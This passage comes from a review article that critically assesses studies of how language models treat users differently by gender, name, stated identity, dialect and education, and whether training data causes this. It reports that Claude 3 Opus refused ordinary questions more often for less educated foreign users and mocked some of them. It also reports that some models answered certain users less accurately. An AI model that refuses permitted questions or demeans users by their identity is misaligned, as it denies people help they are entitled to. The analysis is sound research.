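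The researchers call the higher approval rate for women's code a systematic bias. The gap was 16 percentage points for two Llama models, 10 for DeepSeek's models, 4 for OpenAI's and 3 for Anthropic's. Only the Llama gap was statistically significant on its own.

The reviewers' prompt contained only the code and an instruction to approve it if it was "correct, readable, and maintainable", with nothing to identify who had written it. Any preference for women's code must therefore have been a response to something in the code itself, such as its comments or layout. Women's code was slightly simpler and more maintainable on average, so the reviewers may have been following their instructions.

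The gap may also be due to chance. The significance test (t = 2.67) treated the 1,067 reviews as independent, but they covered only 97 pieces of code, and reviewers are likely to agree about an especially good or bad one. Even a correlation of 0.1 between verdicts on the same code would double the variance and lower *t* to about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold.

A more obvious problem is that the reviewers approved 66% of the code when only 41% passed the tests. At least about a quarter of all reviews must therefore have approved code that failed, though some of it may have failed over a detail such as the output format. An employer who used these models to grade programmers would risk approving faulty code from programmers of any gender.

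### A test that asked for different things

In a third experiment, which had no human participants, Janzen and colleagues wrote "male" and "female" prompts and gave them to models. Between 54% and 57% of the solutions passed the tests, with no significant difference between the versions. The "female" prompts produced longer and more maintainable code.

But the two prompts contained different instructions. The "female" prompt included a request for brief comments in the code and listed qualities such as "readable" and "well-documented". The "male" prompt listed qualities such as "streamlined" and "optimized" and included a request for no extra text. Comments make code longer and raise its maintainability index. The models followed the instructions in each prompt, so we can learn almost nothing from this difference about how they respond to gender.

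### Real conversations from people of known gender

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real conversations from the PRISM dataset described earlier, written by 1,396 people who had stated their gender. They placed each conversation before a new question, as if the same user were continuing the chat, and recorded the answers of Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The new questions were the same for everyone and covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries.

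The direction of the differences varied by subject. Llama recommended higher salaries and gave legal answers more favourable to the user after conversations with women than after conversations with men. Both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for a benefit, even though the question contained all the relevant facts and gender wasn't one of them. Both also gave women more answers that the researchers classed as politically liberal.

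In some subjects, the models' answers to women and men showed statistically significant differences on more than half of the questions. Each question was tested with thousands of conversations, so even a tiny difference would be statistically significant. For the medical and legal questions, the researchers also chose the ones the models were least sure about, where answers are easiest to change. The largest average salary difference between any groups was just over $400. The gender differences in the yes-or-no answers were mostly below about 0.1 in log-odds, which would move a 50% chance of a "yes" to 52.5% at most.

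The study also can't show that wording caused the differences. Many PRISM conversations were about values or controversies, so women and men may have raised different subjects, and some users may have stated their gender. The researchers accounted for the type of conversation, age and ethnicity, but not for the specific topic or what users disclosed about themselves. For example, a user who has just discussed childcare may get a different answer about benefits because of that topic rather than their wording.

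### How the results fit together

| | Van Koevering and Field | Janzen and colleagues | Kearney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Emails, applications and resignation letters | Short Python programs | Factual questions and salaries |
| Wording | 427 real requests, rewritten by GPT-4 | Prompts by 28 people, then solutions from 59 | Conversations with 1,396 people |
| Outcome | Complexity and style | Tests, code quality and AI approval | Chance of a "yes", or a salary |
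| Models | Four, from 2023 and 2024 | More than a dozen, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 | Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B |
| Main result | Softened requests got slightly plainer text | No clear difference in the code | Many small differences, in both directions |

The results on letters and code are compatible, because a softened request could change a model's tone without changing whether its code works. A password checker either accepts the right passwords or doesn't, whatever tone the model uses. A cover letter has no such test, and its tone is part of what the user asked for, so a change in tone could affect the letter.

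The strength of the wording also differed. GPT-4 filled the softened requests with features that are rare in real ones, while the men and women who submitted coding prompts wrote quite similarly. If heavily softened wording shifts a letter by less than half a school grade, the natural difference between men's and women's wording would probably shift it by far less. An effect that small would be undetectable in a study with 13 women, whatever the task.

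Model age is a less likely explanation for the difference, but it limits what any of the studies can show about current products. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the other three models that wrote letters were small or mid-sized even when new. Newer models may be better at separating the tone of a request from the tone a document needs, or they may adapt more closely to each user, since companies now promote personalisation. A study to find out would need current models, letters requested by men and women in their own words, and employers who judge the letters without knowing who requested them.

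## How names, stated identities and dialect change the answer

A user's wording is a weak clue to who they are, but a model often has stronger ones, such as a name stored in its memory, the user's description of themselves, or a message in a recognisable dialect. Most experiments on these clues are counterfactual tests, in which researchers send the same request several times, change only the name, self-description or dialect, and compare the answers.

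### The same request under two names

The founding study is by Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI. In 2024, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, often because the memory feature had saved it after the user mentioned it. The researchers collected 1.1 million English requests from ChatGPT subscribers and sorted them into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. They tested six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, with names typical of women or men and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans.

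GPT-4o judged whether giving one answer in each pair to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype. The researchers withheld which user had received which answer because, when they included this information, GPT-4o rated nearly every difference as harmful, and often still did so after they swapped the labels.

They also had to allow for random variation between replies. One request asked for simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If Ashley gets teaching projects and Anthony gets engineering ones, that could be bias or luck. The researchers therefore subtracted the share of pairs that reversed the stereotype from the share that fitted it. If women's names get teaching projects with probability *w* and men's names with probability *m*, the net rate is:

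*w*(1 − *m*) − (1 − *w*)*m* = *w* − *m*

With *w* at 60% and *m* at 40%, 36% of pairs fit the stereotype and 16% reverse it, so the net rate is 20%. In a simple case like this, the net rate is how much the name changes the chance of a stereotyped answer.

On a random sample of chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. Requests for stories had the highest rates, at more than 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other five models averaged below 1% on every task. The grader also rated the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity. Its ratings did not differ significantly by gender or race.

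The effect can be small on average but large for a few requests, and it is hard to predict which ones. In the ECE example, the two names got different mixes of answers when the user asked for "5" projects, but the same mix when the user asked for "some".

The grader also detected differences too small for any one user to notice. It chose the answer to the woman's name as the one with simpler language in 52.1% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. For stories, it chose the woman's version as the one that more often had a female main character in 52.7% of comparisons. Van Koevering and Field found no effect of names on how complex a letter was, but their 427 requests were too few to detect a difference this small.

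These results are more trustworthy if people agree with the grader, so the researchers asked crowd workers to judge some of the same pairs, including 50 for gender.

| What the grader judged | Correlation with people's ratings | Same direction as people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90 |
| Asian–white stereotypes | 0.75 | 68 |
| Black–white stereotypes | 0.67 | 74 |
| Hispanic–white stereotypes | 0.34 | 42 |
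| Simpler language | 0.48 | 58 |

The gender results are therefore much more reliable than the racial ones. The study found less racial stereotyping than gender stereotyping in most areas, but for Hispanic names the grader may have failed to detect stereotyping that people would have noticed.

The fall in bias by a factor of 3 to 12, mentioned earlier, was measured on a selection of tasks and covers only the later part of post-training. The "before" models had already trained on example answers, so the figure can't show how biased they were after pretraining alone.

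### Dividing the score by ten

OpenAI was still using a version of this test in July 2026. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), each test conversation begins with the user giving a name such as Brian or Ashley. The model greets the user, who then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. GPT-4o again grades the answers for harmful stereotypes.

The test has more than 600 requests, which OpenAI chose because GPT-4o mini's answers to them were often biased. OpenAI considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so it divides each model's score by 10 to estimate bias in normal use.

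Testing hard requests is sensible, because the name makes no difference to most requests in random chats. The division is harder to defend, because it assumes that the hard requests exaggerate every model's bias by the same factor, although OpenAI picked them because one model from 2024 failed on them.

As an invented example, suppose GPT-4o mini scores 5% on the hard requests and 0.5% in normal use, so dividing the hard-request score by 10 gives the right answer. A newer model might also score 0.5% in normal use but only 2% on the hard requests, because its bias appears on different requests. Dividing by 10 would then give 0.2%, and the newer model would look less than half as biased even though nothing had improved. The estimate could also be too high, if a new model's remaining bias were mostly in fairy tales and similar requests that the test overrepresents.

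OpenAI could avoid the problem with a method it already uses elsewhere in the same document. It has GPT-5.6 answer real ChatGPT conversations again to estimate how often the model will break the company's content rules. Repeating this with the names changed would directly measure the rate in normal use. OpenAI instead shows the divided scores in a chart and doesn't discuss them.

The effect of a name also depends on how it reaches the model. In the 2024 study, stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from custom instructions, a profile users can write themselves. In the GPT-5.6 test, the user gives the name in the conversation, so the result may not apply to names in memory.

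### What a name can and can't signal

A name test keeps the request the same, so it misses differences that arise because women and men, or people of different backgrounds, write differently or ask about different things. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this. They tested only English requests, two genders and four racial groups, and drew their name lists largely from American sources. The GPT-5.6 test covers only gender.

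A name may also be too weak a signal to reveal a bias that exists. This is a problem for *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), in which six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered emails as university librarians. The emails asked for articles on a special collection, the origin of a sports team's name or the population of a city. Each email ended with an invented name and the sender's role, such as undergraduate or faculty member.

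The researchers trained classifiers to guess the sender's group from the words in the reply, and did not grade the replies. They reasoned that if a model treats every group the same, the guesses will be right no more often than chance, which is 16.7% for six racial and ethnic groups. The only result significantly above that was 18.6%, for a small Llama model. The same model was the only one for which a classifier could predict the sender's sex better than chance, and it was right just 55% of the time.

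That small difference came mainly from the word "dear", which appeared in 66.2% of Llama's replies to women and 48.4% of its replies to men. The paper says the word made a female recipient about 2,700 times as likely, but these percentages imply that it only about doubled the odds.

Wang and colleagues found no racial difference in the AI models' replies. By contrast, a 2006 audit they cite found that human librarians sent less complete and less courteous replies to queries signed with African American or Arab-sounding names. The finding about AI models is less convincing because of how the researchers chose names. They picked first names by sex alone, so only the surname could indicate race. They then assigned surnames at random, in line with census figures, so a sender labelled Black could easily have a surname that most Americans would associate with white people. One of the six groups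 was people of two or more races, and no surname is typical of them. A model that discriminated by surname would therefore have treated many of these senders alike.

When emails stated the sender's role outright, the same method found large differences. The classifiers identified the role from Claude's replies up to 54% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. This shows that models adjust their replies to what users say about themselves. A librarian has good reason to answer a professor and an alumnus differently, though, since their access to the collections may differ.

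### Biographies and accuracy

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether such adjustments make answers less accurate. They put 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, all multiple-choice, to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, with a short biography of the user before each question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four biographies written to differ only in education and country.

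| User | Science: GPT-4 | Science: Claude | Science: Llama | Misconceptions: GPT-4 | Misconceptions: Claude | Misconceptions: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 44.1 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 48.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 | 79.1 | 74.1 | 45.7 |
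| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 | 80.2 | 66.2 | 50.1 |

Claude's results fit the paper's title best. Its science score was about the same for the educated American and the educated Iranian, but less education lowered the score by about 2 points for the American and by 25 points for the Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Llama's science score fell with every biography, and it fell further for the educated American than for the less educated one. Its score on misconceptions rose with every biography. Adding any text before a question seems to have affected Llama's scores more than whom the text described.

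The results varied with the biography. In another set of biographies, GPT-4's science score fell by 2 to 3 points for less educated users from the United States, Iran and China. Claude scored lower for educated Iranians than with no biography, but as well or better for educated Chinese users. The paper's phrase for the disadvantaged group, "outside the US", is therefore too broad.

For users with limited English, all three models did significantly worse on questions about misconceptions. Claude and Llama also did worse on science questions, though the evidence was weaker (p < 0.1). These users' biographies were written in broken English, so the experiment can't separate the effect of what they said about their English from how they wrote.

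Claude also refused less educated foreign users more often. It gave no answer to 10.9% of their questions, compared with 3.8% for educated foreigners, 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.6% with no biography. GPT-4 almost never refused anyone. In one case, Claude would not tell a man from a Russian village on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, though it answered other users. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in under 1% of those to educated ones.

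Some of the mockery may have come from Claude imitating the user instead of answering him. The biography came directly before the question, with no explanation of its purpose. When Alexei, a Russian who likes fishing, asked about investing, the reply was in broken English and included the line "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." A model imitating Alexei will get questions wrong if it predicts that he would. Imitation can't explain every case, because in other replies Claude told users that a question was beyond their life experience.

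Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot as Alexei does, but the researchers consider the test relevant because a memory feature can build up a similar profile over many chats. All three models are from 2023 or 2024, so the study can't show whether current models still do this.

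### Equal access, different tone

*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) used a much plainer signal of identity. Users stated in one sentence whether they were younger or older, male or female, and US-born or an immigrant, then asked for career advice. Llama 3.1 70B and an early 2024 version of GPT-4 each answered 30 requests from all eight kinds of user.

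Neither model refused any of its 240 requests. A true refusal rate of about 1% could produce that result by chance, but a rate near Claude's 10.9% could not. The requests were uncontroversial and every user was a "professional", so these results don't contradict what happened to Alexei.

The researchers then looked for differences in tone. GPT-4 used hedges such as "might" and "perhaps" more often with younger men. It averaged 0.73 for younger men born in the United States and 0.40 for older US-born women. The paper defines these figures as hedges per 100 words, but every average it reports is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests they are hedges per reply, averaged over 30 replies. If so, GPT-4 used 22 hedges with the younger US-born men and 12 with the older women, a difference of about one hedge for every three replies.

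Even that difference may be due to chance. The study made 224 comparisons, covering 28 pairs of identities, four measures of tone and two models. About 11 of them would look significant at the usual 0.05 threshold if identity had no effect. The researchers, who call the findings exploratory, didn't correct for this, and the lowest p-value among the differences they highlight is 0.012. The study is therefore very weak evidence of unequal tone, though it is decent evidence of equal access to ordinary career advice.

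### Harsher judgements of men

There is stronger evidence of a difference in tone when users ask a model to judge their own bad behaviour. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents GAMA-Bench, a test with 1,298 scenarios in which the user has clearly wronged someone. In one, a beekeeper has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else without asking the partner who also runs the hives. Each scenario has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman".

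Ten models answered, including several from 2026. Gemini 3 Pro scored the answers on condemning words, sympathetic words, how serious they made the situation sound and how fully they blamed the user. The table shows the blame score, from 0 to 100, for five of the models and the average for all ten.

| Model | Couples: male user | Couples: female user | Public conflicts: male user | Public conflicts: female user |
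|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2 | 67.9 | 78.2 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9 | 66.6 | 61.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2 | 61.0 | 71.4 | 66.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 76.7 | 39.3 | 70.9 | 68.2 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7 | 88.2 | 84.3 | 82.5 |
| Average of ten models | 82.8 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 62.8 |

All ten models blamed men more in both kinds of conflict. In the scenarios about couples, the average gap was 23 points, and the answers for men also contained about three more condemning words. But every couple was a man and a woman, so changing one person's gender also changed the partner's, and the models might be reacting to the gender of the person who was wronged. Including same-sex couples would have shown whose gender caused the gap.

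In the public conflicts, such as taking credit for a colleague's work, only the user's gender changes. The gap there was 6 points, and the models rated the situation as about equally serious for men and women. That gap is the better estimate of how much the user's own gender matters, although the two sets also differ in subject.

Even if men's violence against female partners is more dangerous on average, that can't fully explain the larger gap. The gap was 19 points for minor violence but 21 for financial control and 26 for invading a partner's privacy, where physical strength matters less.

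The scores don't depend much on which grader is used. When the researchers replaced Gemini with GPT-5.4, the gaps had the same direction in 97.5% of cases. Gemini's judgments also matched the majority view of three human annotators about 80% of the time, based on 200 pairs of answers that the annotators compared without knowing the user's gender. The human comparison matters because two AI graders could share a bias.

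The study has no version in which the user's gender is unstated, so it can't show whether models are too hard on men or too easy on women. The harsher answer to a man who reads someone else's messages may well be deserved, in which case the woman gets the worse advice. Either way, the models hold men and women to different standards for the same act. Si and colleagues also tested several sizes of Qwen3. The gap was, if anything, larger in bigger models, and letting a model reason before answering didn't reliably reduce it.

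### Dialect

The best-known study of dialect is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann and colleagues, Nature, 2024). As described earlier, dialect led models to negative judgements that a stated race did not. According to Haq and Saldías, this contrast was especially strong in the newer models of the time.

The title refers to decisions about people, so the paper mainly concerns third-person fairness. Its results should worry an employer who uses a model to screen applicants, but they don't show whether someone who writes to a chatbot in African American Language gets a worse answer.

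Haq and Saldías compared the effects of a user's stated identity and dialect. They had two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, complete 2,219 fragments of Wikipedia text about gender, race, religion and politics, which produced more than 24,000 responses. In some versions, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the user stated no identity and wrote the instruction in African American Language, Singaporean English or standard English.

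The dialect requests were refused less often than requests that stated an identity, and the answers were also less sanitised, meaning slightly more negative about sensitive subjects. Less sanitised answers can be more informative. In one example about an American politician, the answers to dialect requests mentioned his conviction, while those to users who stated their identity were vague about it.

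The researchers conclude that safety training makes models react to identity words but not to dialect. Their counts suggest a simpler explanation for much of the result. Qwen refused nothing, and 98% of Gemma's refusals were evasions rather than safety refusals. Gemma would ask for the full prompt, for example, which is reasonable when the prompt is half a sentence. It rarely evaded prompts in African American Language, and did so slightly less often for standard English with no stated identity. The drop in refusals for African American Language therefore came from removing the identity statement, not from the dialect. Only Singaporean English had fewer refusals than standard English with no stated identity.

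The effect of stating an identity is more worrying. The requests had nothing to do with race and differed in only one word, the user's stated identity. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse or evade a request when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white, and 1.8 points less likely when he said he was Singaporean.

This experiment used an imitation of the dialect, written with the help of a language model, and only in the instruction. Someone who speaks the dialect would write the whole request differently, and might not ask for a sentence about anarchism.

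### Signal, task and outcome

The studies seem to conflict partly because they tested different things.

| Study | Signal | Task | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | Name | Everyday requests | Stereotypes and quality | Stereotypes in under 0.1% of random pairs, no clear difference in quality |
| Wang and colleagues | Name, stated role | Library questions | Choice of words | Almost none by race or sex, clear differences by role |
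| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Biography | Exam questions | Accuracy and refusals | Large drop for some users with Claude, little with GPT-4 |
| Amiri-Margavi and colleagues | One-sentence identity | Career advice | Refusals and tone | No refusals, uncertain differences in tone |
| Si and colleagues | Stated gender | Judging the user's misconduct | Blame and sympathy | Men blamed more by all ten models |
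| Hofmann and colleagues | Dialect, stated race | Judging a speaker | Attitude to the speaker | Negative when only dialect signalled race |
| Haq and Saldías | Dialect, stated identity | Completing sentences | Refusals and negativity | More refusals for users who said they were Black |

Differences tend to be larger when users state their identity. Names had tiny effects, while a stated gender or a full biography sometimes had large ones. This may be because a statement gives the model more information, or because the model treats the stated detail as relevant, which is reasonable when someone begins a request with "I am a man".

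The task also matters, as it did with code and letters. A model can treat two users differently on a science question only by giving one of them a wrong answer, but it can favour one user in a moral judgement without saying anything false. The results on blame are therefore harder to call errors than Claude's wrong answers to the Iranian user, even though the blame results come from much newer models.

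OpenAI's name test finds a difference of less than 0.1% between men and women, while GAMA-Bench finds a gap of 6 to 23 points. The studies use different scales, tasks and signals of gender, so their results don't show which of these differences matters most. Running the GAMA-Bench scenarios with a name in the model's memory instead of "I am a man" would separate the effect of the signal from that of the task.

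## Whether the data causes the unequal treatment

Counterfactual tests can show that a model treats two users differently, but not why. To find out whether the training data causes the difference, researchers need to change the data and see whether the difference shrinks.

### What would show that the data is the cause

Let *G*(*D*) be the gap in service between two groups of users, such as the difference in how often they get a correct answer, when a model has learned from data *D*. Let *D′* be the same data with one feature altered, such as the ratio of "he" to "she". Then:

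effect of that feature = *G*(*D*) − *G*(*D′*)

Suppose a model answers men correctly 90% of the time and women 86%. If a second version, trained on rebalanced text, has a gap of 1 percentage point, the imbalance in the original text caused 3 of the 4 points and something else caused the remaining point.

This works only if everything else stays the same, including the model's size, the amount of text, the post-training and the users' requests. Researchers also have to train each version several times. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated part of a model's training with the same text in the same order, and the results still varied. They attributed this to how training divides work between processors.

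The full experiment is expensive. Even BERT, a small language model from 2018, takes more than 500 hours of processor time to train, and Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Outside researchers can rarely afford to retrain a large model, and they can't alter the data behind a closed one. Most therefore study either the training data or the model's behavior, depending on which they can access. For example, Bailey and colleagues measured masculine bias in web text but didn't test a chatbot. Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured a chatbot's accuracy without knowing what data it was trained on.

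Other studies measure a model's associations, the step between its training data and its treatment of users. *Gender trouble in language models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) tested how strongly 16 models associate 110 illnesses with different gender identities. Many of the models linked physical illnesses to men and mental illnesses to transgender and gender-diverse people. The paper traces such associations to stereotypes on the internet and warns that they could lead to misdiagnosis. Both are reasonable suspicions, but the study tested neither, since it didn't alter any training text or observe any diagnoses.

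### Editing the text a model learns from

Changing the data takes the least computing power when researchers give a finished model a short round of further training, called fine-tuning, on edited text. Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From Showgirls to Performers*, compiled 692 pairs of gendered words and neutral alternatives, such as "fireman" and "fire fighter". They made these replacements in about 514,000 tokens of news, web pages and Wikipedia, and in one version also changed "he" and "she" to "they". They then fine-tuned three models that were small by 2024 standards.

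The table shows the results after three passes through the version with both changes. The first measure is how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, where 50% is ideal. The second is a statistic from Reddit sentences, where a negative number indicates stereotyping. The third is the share of completions that are hurtful when a sentence mentions a man or a woman.

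| Model | Stereotype preferred (%): before | After | Reddit statistic: before | After | Hurtful completions (%): before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.9 | 54.2 | −1.28 | −1.54 | 14.0 | 12.4 |
| Phi-1.5 | 55.7 | 51.9 | −1.83 | −2.71 | 7.9 | 9.3 |
| RoBERTa | 60.2 | 49.0 | −0.50 | 0.22 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

RoBERTa improved on all three measures, while Phi-1.5 improved on the first and got worse on the other two. GPT-2's improvement on the first measure amounts to only 7 of 262 sentence pairs. Bartl and Leavy compared the fine-tuned models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on the unedited text, so some of the changes may come from the extra training rather than the neutral words. The study is mainly useful as history and as a warning that one measure of bias can improve while another gets worse.

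In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment by training small models from scratch, which took about 30 hours of processor time per run. Their corpus has 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has heard or read. Words for men made up 2.07% of the corpus and words for women 1.03%.

For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender reversed, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. This balanced the corpus but made it about 59% larger. As a control, they trained another model on the original corpus plus the same number of duplicate sentences, chosen at random. Both models did slightly worse on language tests than one trained on the original corpus alone. But the balanced text clearly reduced the preference for stereotypes, while the random duplicates reduced it only a little.

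The control matters because more capable models tend to score as more biased. Across nine small models of this kind, ability and bias had a correlation of 0.83. Any change that slows a model's learning could therefore appear to reduce stereotyping. The random duplicates slowed learning just as much, so the balance itself must account for most of the improvement.

The researchers ran a similar experiment on the 3.39% of sentences that a classifier had labelled toxic or hateful. Deleting these substantially reduced the model's bias, but deleting the same number of other sentences did not. When Llama 3.3 instead rewrote the toxic sentences in inoffensive language, bias fell surprisingly little. The researchers suggest that Llama may have introduced biases of its own. Another possibility is that the rewritten sentences kept the original stereotypes. If so, filtering out only rude words will leave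 in much of the text from which a model learns to stereotype.

The paper plots these effects as curves, so their exact size is hard to state. Their direction was consistent when the researchers repeated the gender experiment with four random starting points. But these small models fill in missing words and can't act as assistants, so the experiment shows only that the data affects the probabilities a model assigns to sentences.

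### Changing pronouns during a larger model's training

Nadkarni and colleagues worked with OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. OLMo 2's developers published copies of the model from many points in training, so the researchers could start from one of those copies, edit the text that came next and repeat that part of the training.

They tested the model on sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", where it had to identify which worker the pronoun refers to. They selected pairs of sentences that the model got right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't. In training documents that mentioned the workers' occupations, they changed every stereotypical pronoun to the opposite one. They then retrained the model on the edited text three times and compared it with versions retrained on the original.

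The edit reduced bias in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), both for occupations stereotyped as male and for those stereotyped as female. The smaller model was more biased to begin with and improved more. These results are the most direct evidence that pronouns in the training text cause some of a model's gender bias, because the edited and original runs otherwise differed only by chance.

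The experiment doesn't measure how much of a finished model's bias comes from pronouns. The researchers tested only sentences on which the model had already shown bias, so the size of the improvement wouldn't apply to sentences in general. The edits covered short stretches early in training, such as steps 2,000 to 2,150 for the larger model, and months of further training on ordinary text might restore the stereotype. However, Nadkarni and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Biderman and colleagues swapped pronouns late in training and also reduced bias.

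In a separate experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues removed documents that contained both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". The models then learned fewer of these facts, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 points higher than if they had always guessed the most common answer. They had evidently learned many of the facts from earlier text or less direct clues. Adding documents that contained both halves helped the models learn facts sooner.

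Researchers could use the same method to study Western defaults. They could change the tips in a model's training stories about restaurants from 20% to 5%, repeat the training and ask for tipping advice for a diner in Madrid. Judging by the experiment with facts, the edit would probably change some of the answers, but the model could still infer American customs from text that never states a percentage.

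All three data experiments measured stereotypes or assumptions about the people in a sentence, not whether women who use a model get worse answers than men. Testing that would require giving the edited and unedited models the same post-training and then running a counterfactual test on both. Nadkarni and colleagues' method makes this possible for open models, though it would take much more compute than repeating 150 steps.

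### When a model departs from its data

*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) concludes that an imbalance in the training data can't be the only explanation for gender bias. It tested speech translation systems whose training data the researchers could inspect. The data leaned clearly masculine, but the systems did not consistently give each word the gender it most often had there, which they would have done if they simply copied the data.

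This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model keeps a separate count for each word. The data could still be the cause, because a model could learn from thousands of other words that masculine forms are usually a safe choice, then use one for a word that is mostly feminine. A full test would change the overall balance of masculine and feminine forms in the data without changing the examples of that word.

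Adding training text in a genderless language isn't a dependable way to remove a gender default. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) compared Llama 2 with Latxa, a version of it with further training on Basque. The researchers expected Latxa to make fewer gendered associations because Basque has no grammatical gender, but its occupation recommendations were more skewed. In the American setting, Llama 2's skew was up to four times smaller. However, Latxa had started as a mostly English model and the researchers tested it only in English, so its Basque training may have had little chance to reduce the skew.

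### Does bias inside a model predict bias in its uses?

Researchers often measure associations inside a model and expect them to affect whatever people build with it. Early evidence for this was weak. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025) reports that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found a weak or inconsistent relationship between bias in word embeddings and bias in tasks such as working out whom a pronoun refers to.

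In 2022, Steed and colleagues named the idea the bias transfer hypothesis and tested it on models they had fine-tuned for particular tasks, and it mostly failed there too. According to Bartl and Leavy, they found that bias in the fine-tuning data affected the results more than bias from pretraining did. If that holds for chatbots, the example answers people write for fine-tuning may affect how the chatbots treat users more than the web text used in pretraining does.

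In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) argue that these findings don't carry over to models that people adapt only by prompting. They tested two Llama 3 models, Falcon 40B and a small Mistral model. For 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose the occupation when a sentence contained "he" instead of "she". They did this first using the probabilities the model gave to the next words, then using its answers to a multiple-choice prompt. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

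Correlations were similarly high for age but lower for religion (at least 0.69) and nationality (at least 0.42). The researchers make no claim about causes. Both measurements also used the same sentences, so they are close to being one test in two formats. The researchers had a good reason for this design, since others had blamed mismatched measures for the earlier conflicting results. But it makes a high correlation much more likely than if the second test had measured, say, the quality of a cover letter.

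A high correlation also doesn't mean the bias stays the same size. When the researchers measured it from next-word probabilities, Llama 3 8B had an average gap of 27.7 percentage points on sentences where only one answer made sense. With the multiple-choice prompt, the gap was 7.3 points, and adding a few worked examples reduced it to 5.6. On ambiguous sentences, the gap stayed between 46 and 49 points. The prompt therefore helped the model use the information in the sentence, but made little difference when the sentence didn't settle the answer and the model relied on a default.

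Arzaghi and colleagues came closer to a causal test by changing the model itself. They started from questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", which a model could answer with "women" or "men", and measured the gap between the two probabilities:

gap = |P(stereotypical answer) − P(opposite answer)|

They then trained Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 to narrow this gap, while penalising changes to the models' behaviour on neutral text. Finally, they used the models in systems that classify people by credit risk, employment and income. In most settings, the systems with less internal bias also treated men and women more equally, with no significant loss of accuracy.

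This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers reduced the internal bias and then measured the effect. They also chose each final system for its accuracy, not its fairness, so they didn't select the results that looked fairest. But the model's internal bias was only part of the problem, because adding other methods, such as counterfactual augmentation of the task's own data, improved fairness further. The study is also about third-person fairness, so it doesn't show that a borrower who asks a chatbot for help gets better advice.

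*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) tested whether a user's social group changes how expert a model takes the user to be and how it answers. The paper added a line such as "For reference, I'm a…" to questions and used the model's internal numbers to measure its view of the user's expertise. The user's gender and race both shifted this view but had little effect on the feature of the answers that the paper measured. Socioeconomic status affected both.

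The researchers rightly conclude that tests of behaviour underestimate the associations inside a model. But someone who saw only the internal numbers would have overestimated how differently the model answers women and men. As with the hairdressers in the image tests, the associations a model encodes are a poor guide to its outputs. A latent association could still affect the model's answers later if an update or an unusual request brings it out.

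### Comparing models with different data

Comparing finished models takes much less computing than retraining one. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) compares CLIP models, which match images with text. The researchers used a regression to separate the effect of the dataset from the effects of model size and design, and found that the choice of dataset predicts internal bias. "Downstream performance" in the title means accuracy at tasks such as classifying images, not fairness to users. Datasets weren't assigned to models at random, so the regression can't rule out that other differences in how developers trained the models explain the result.

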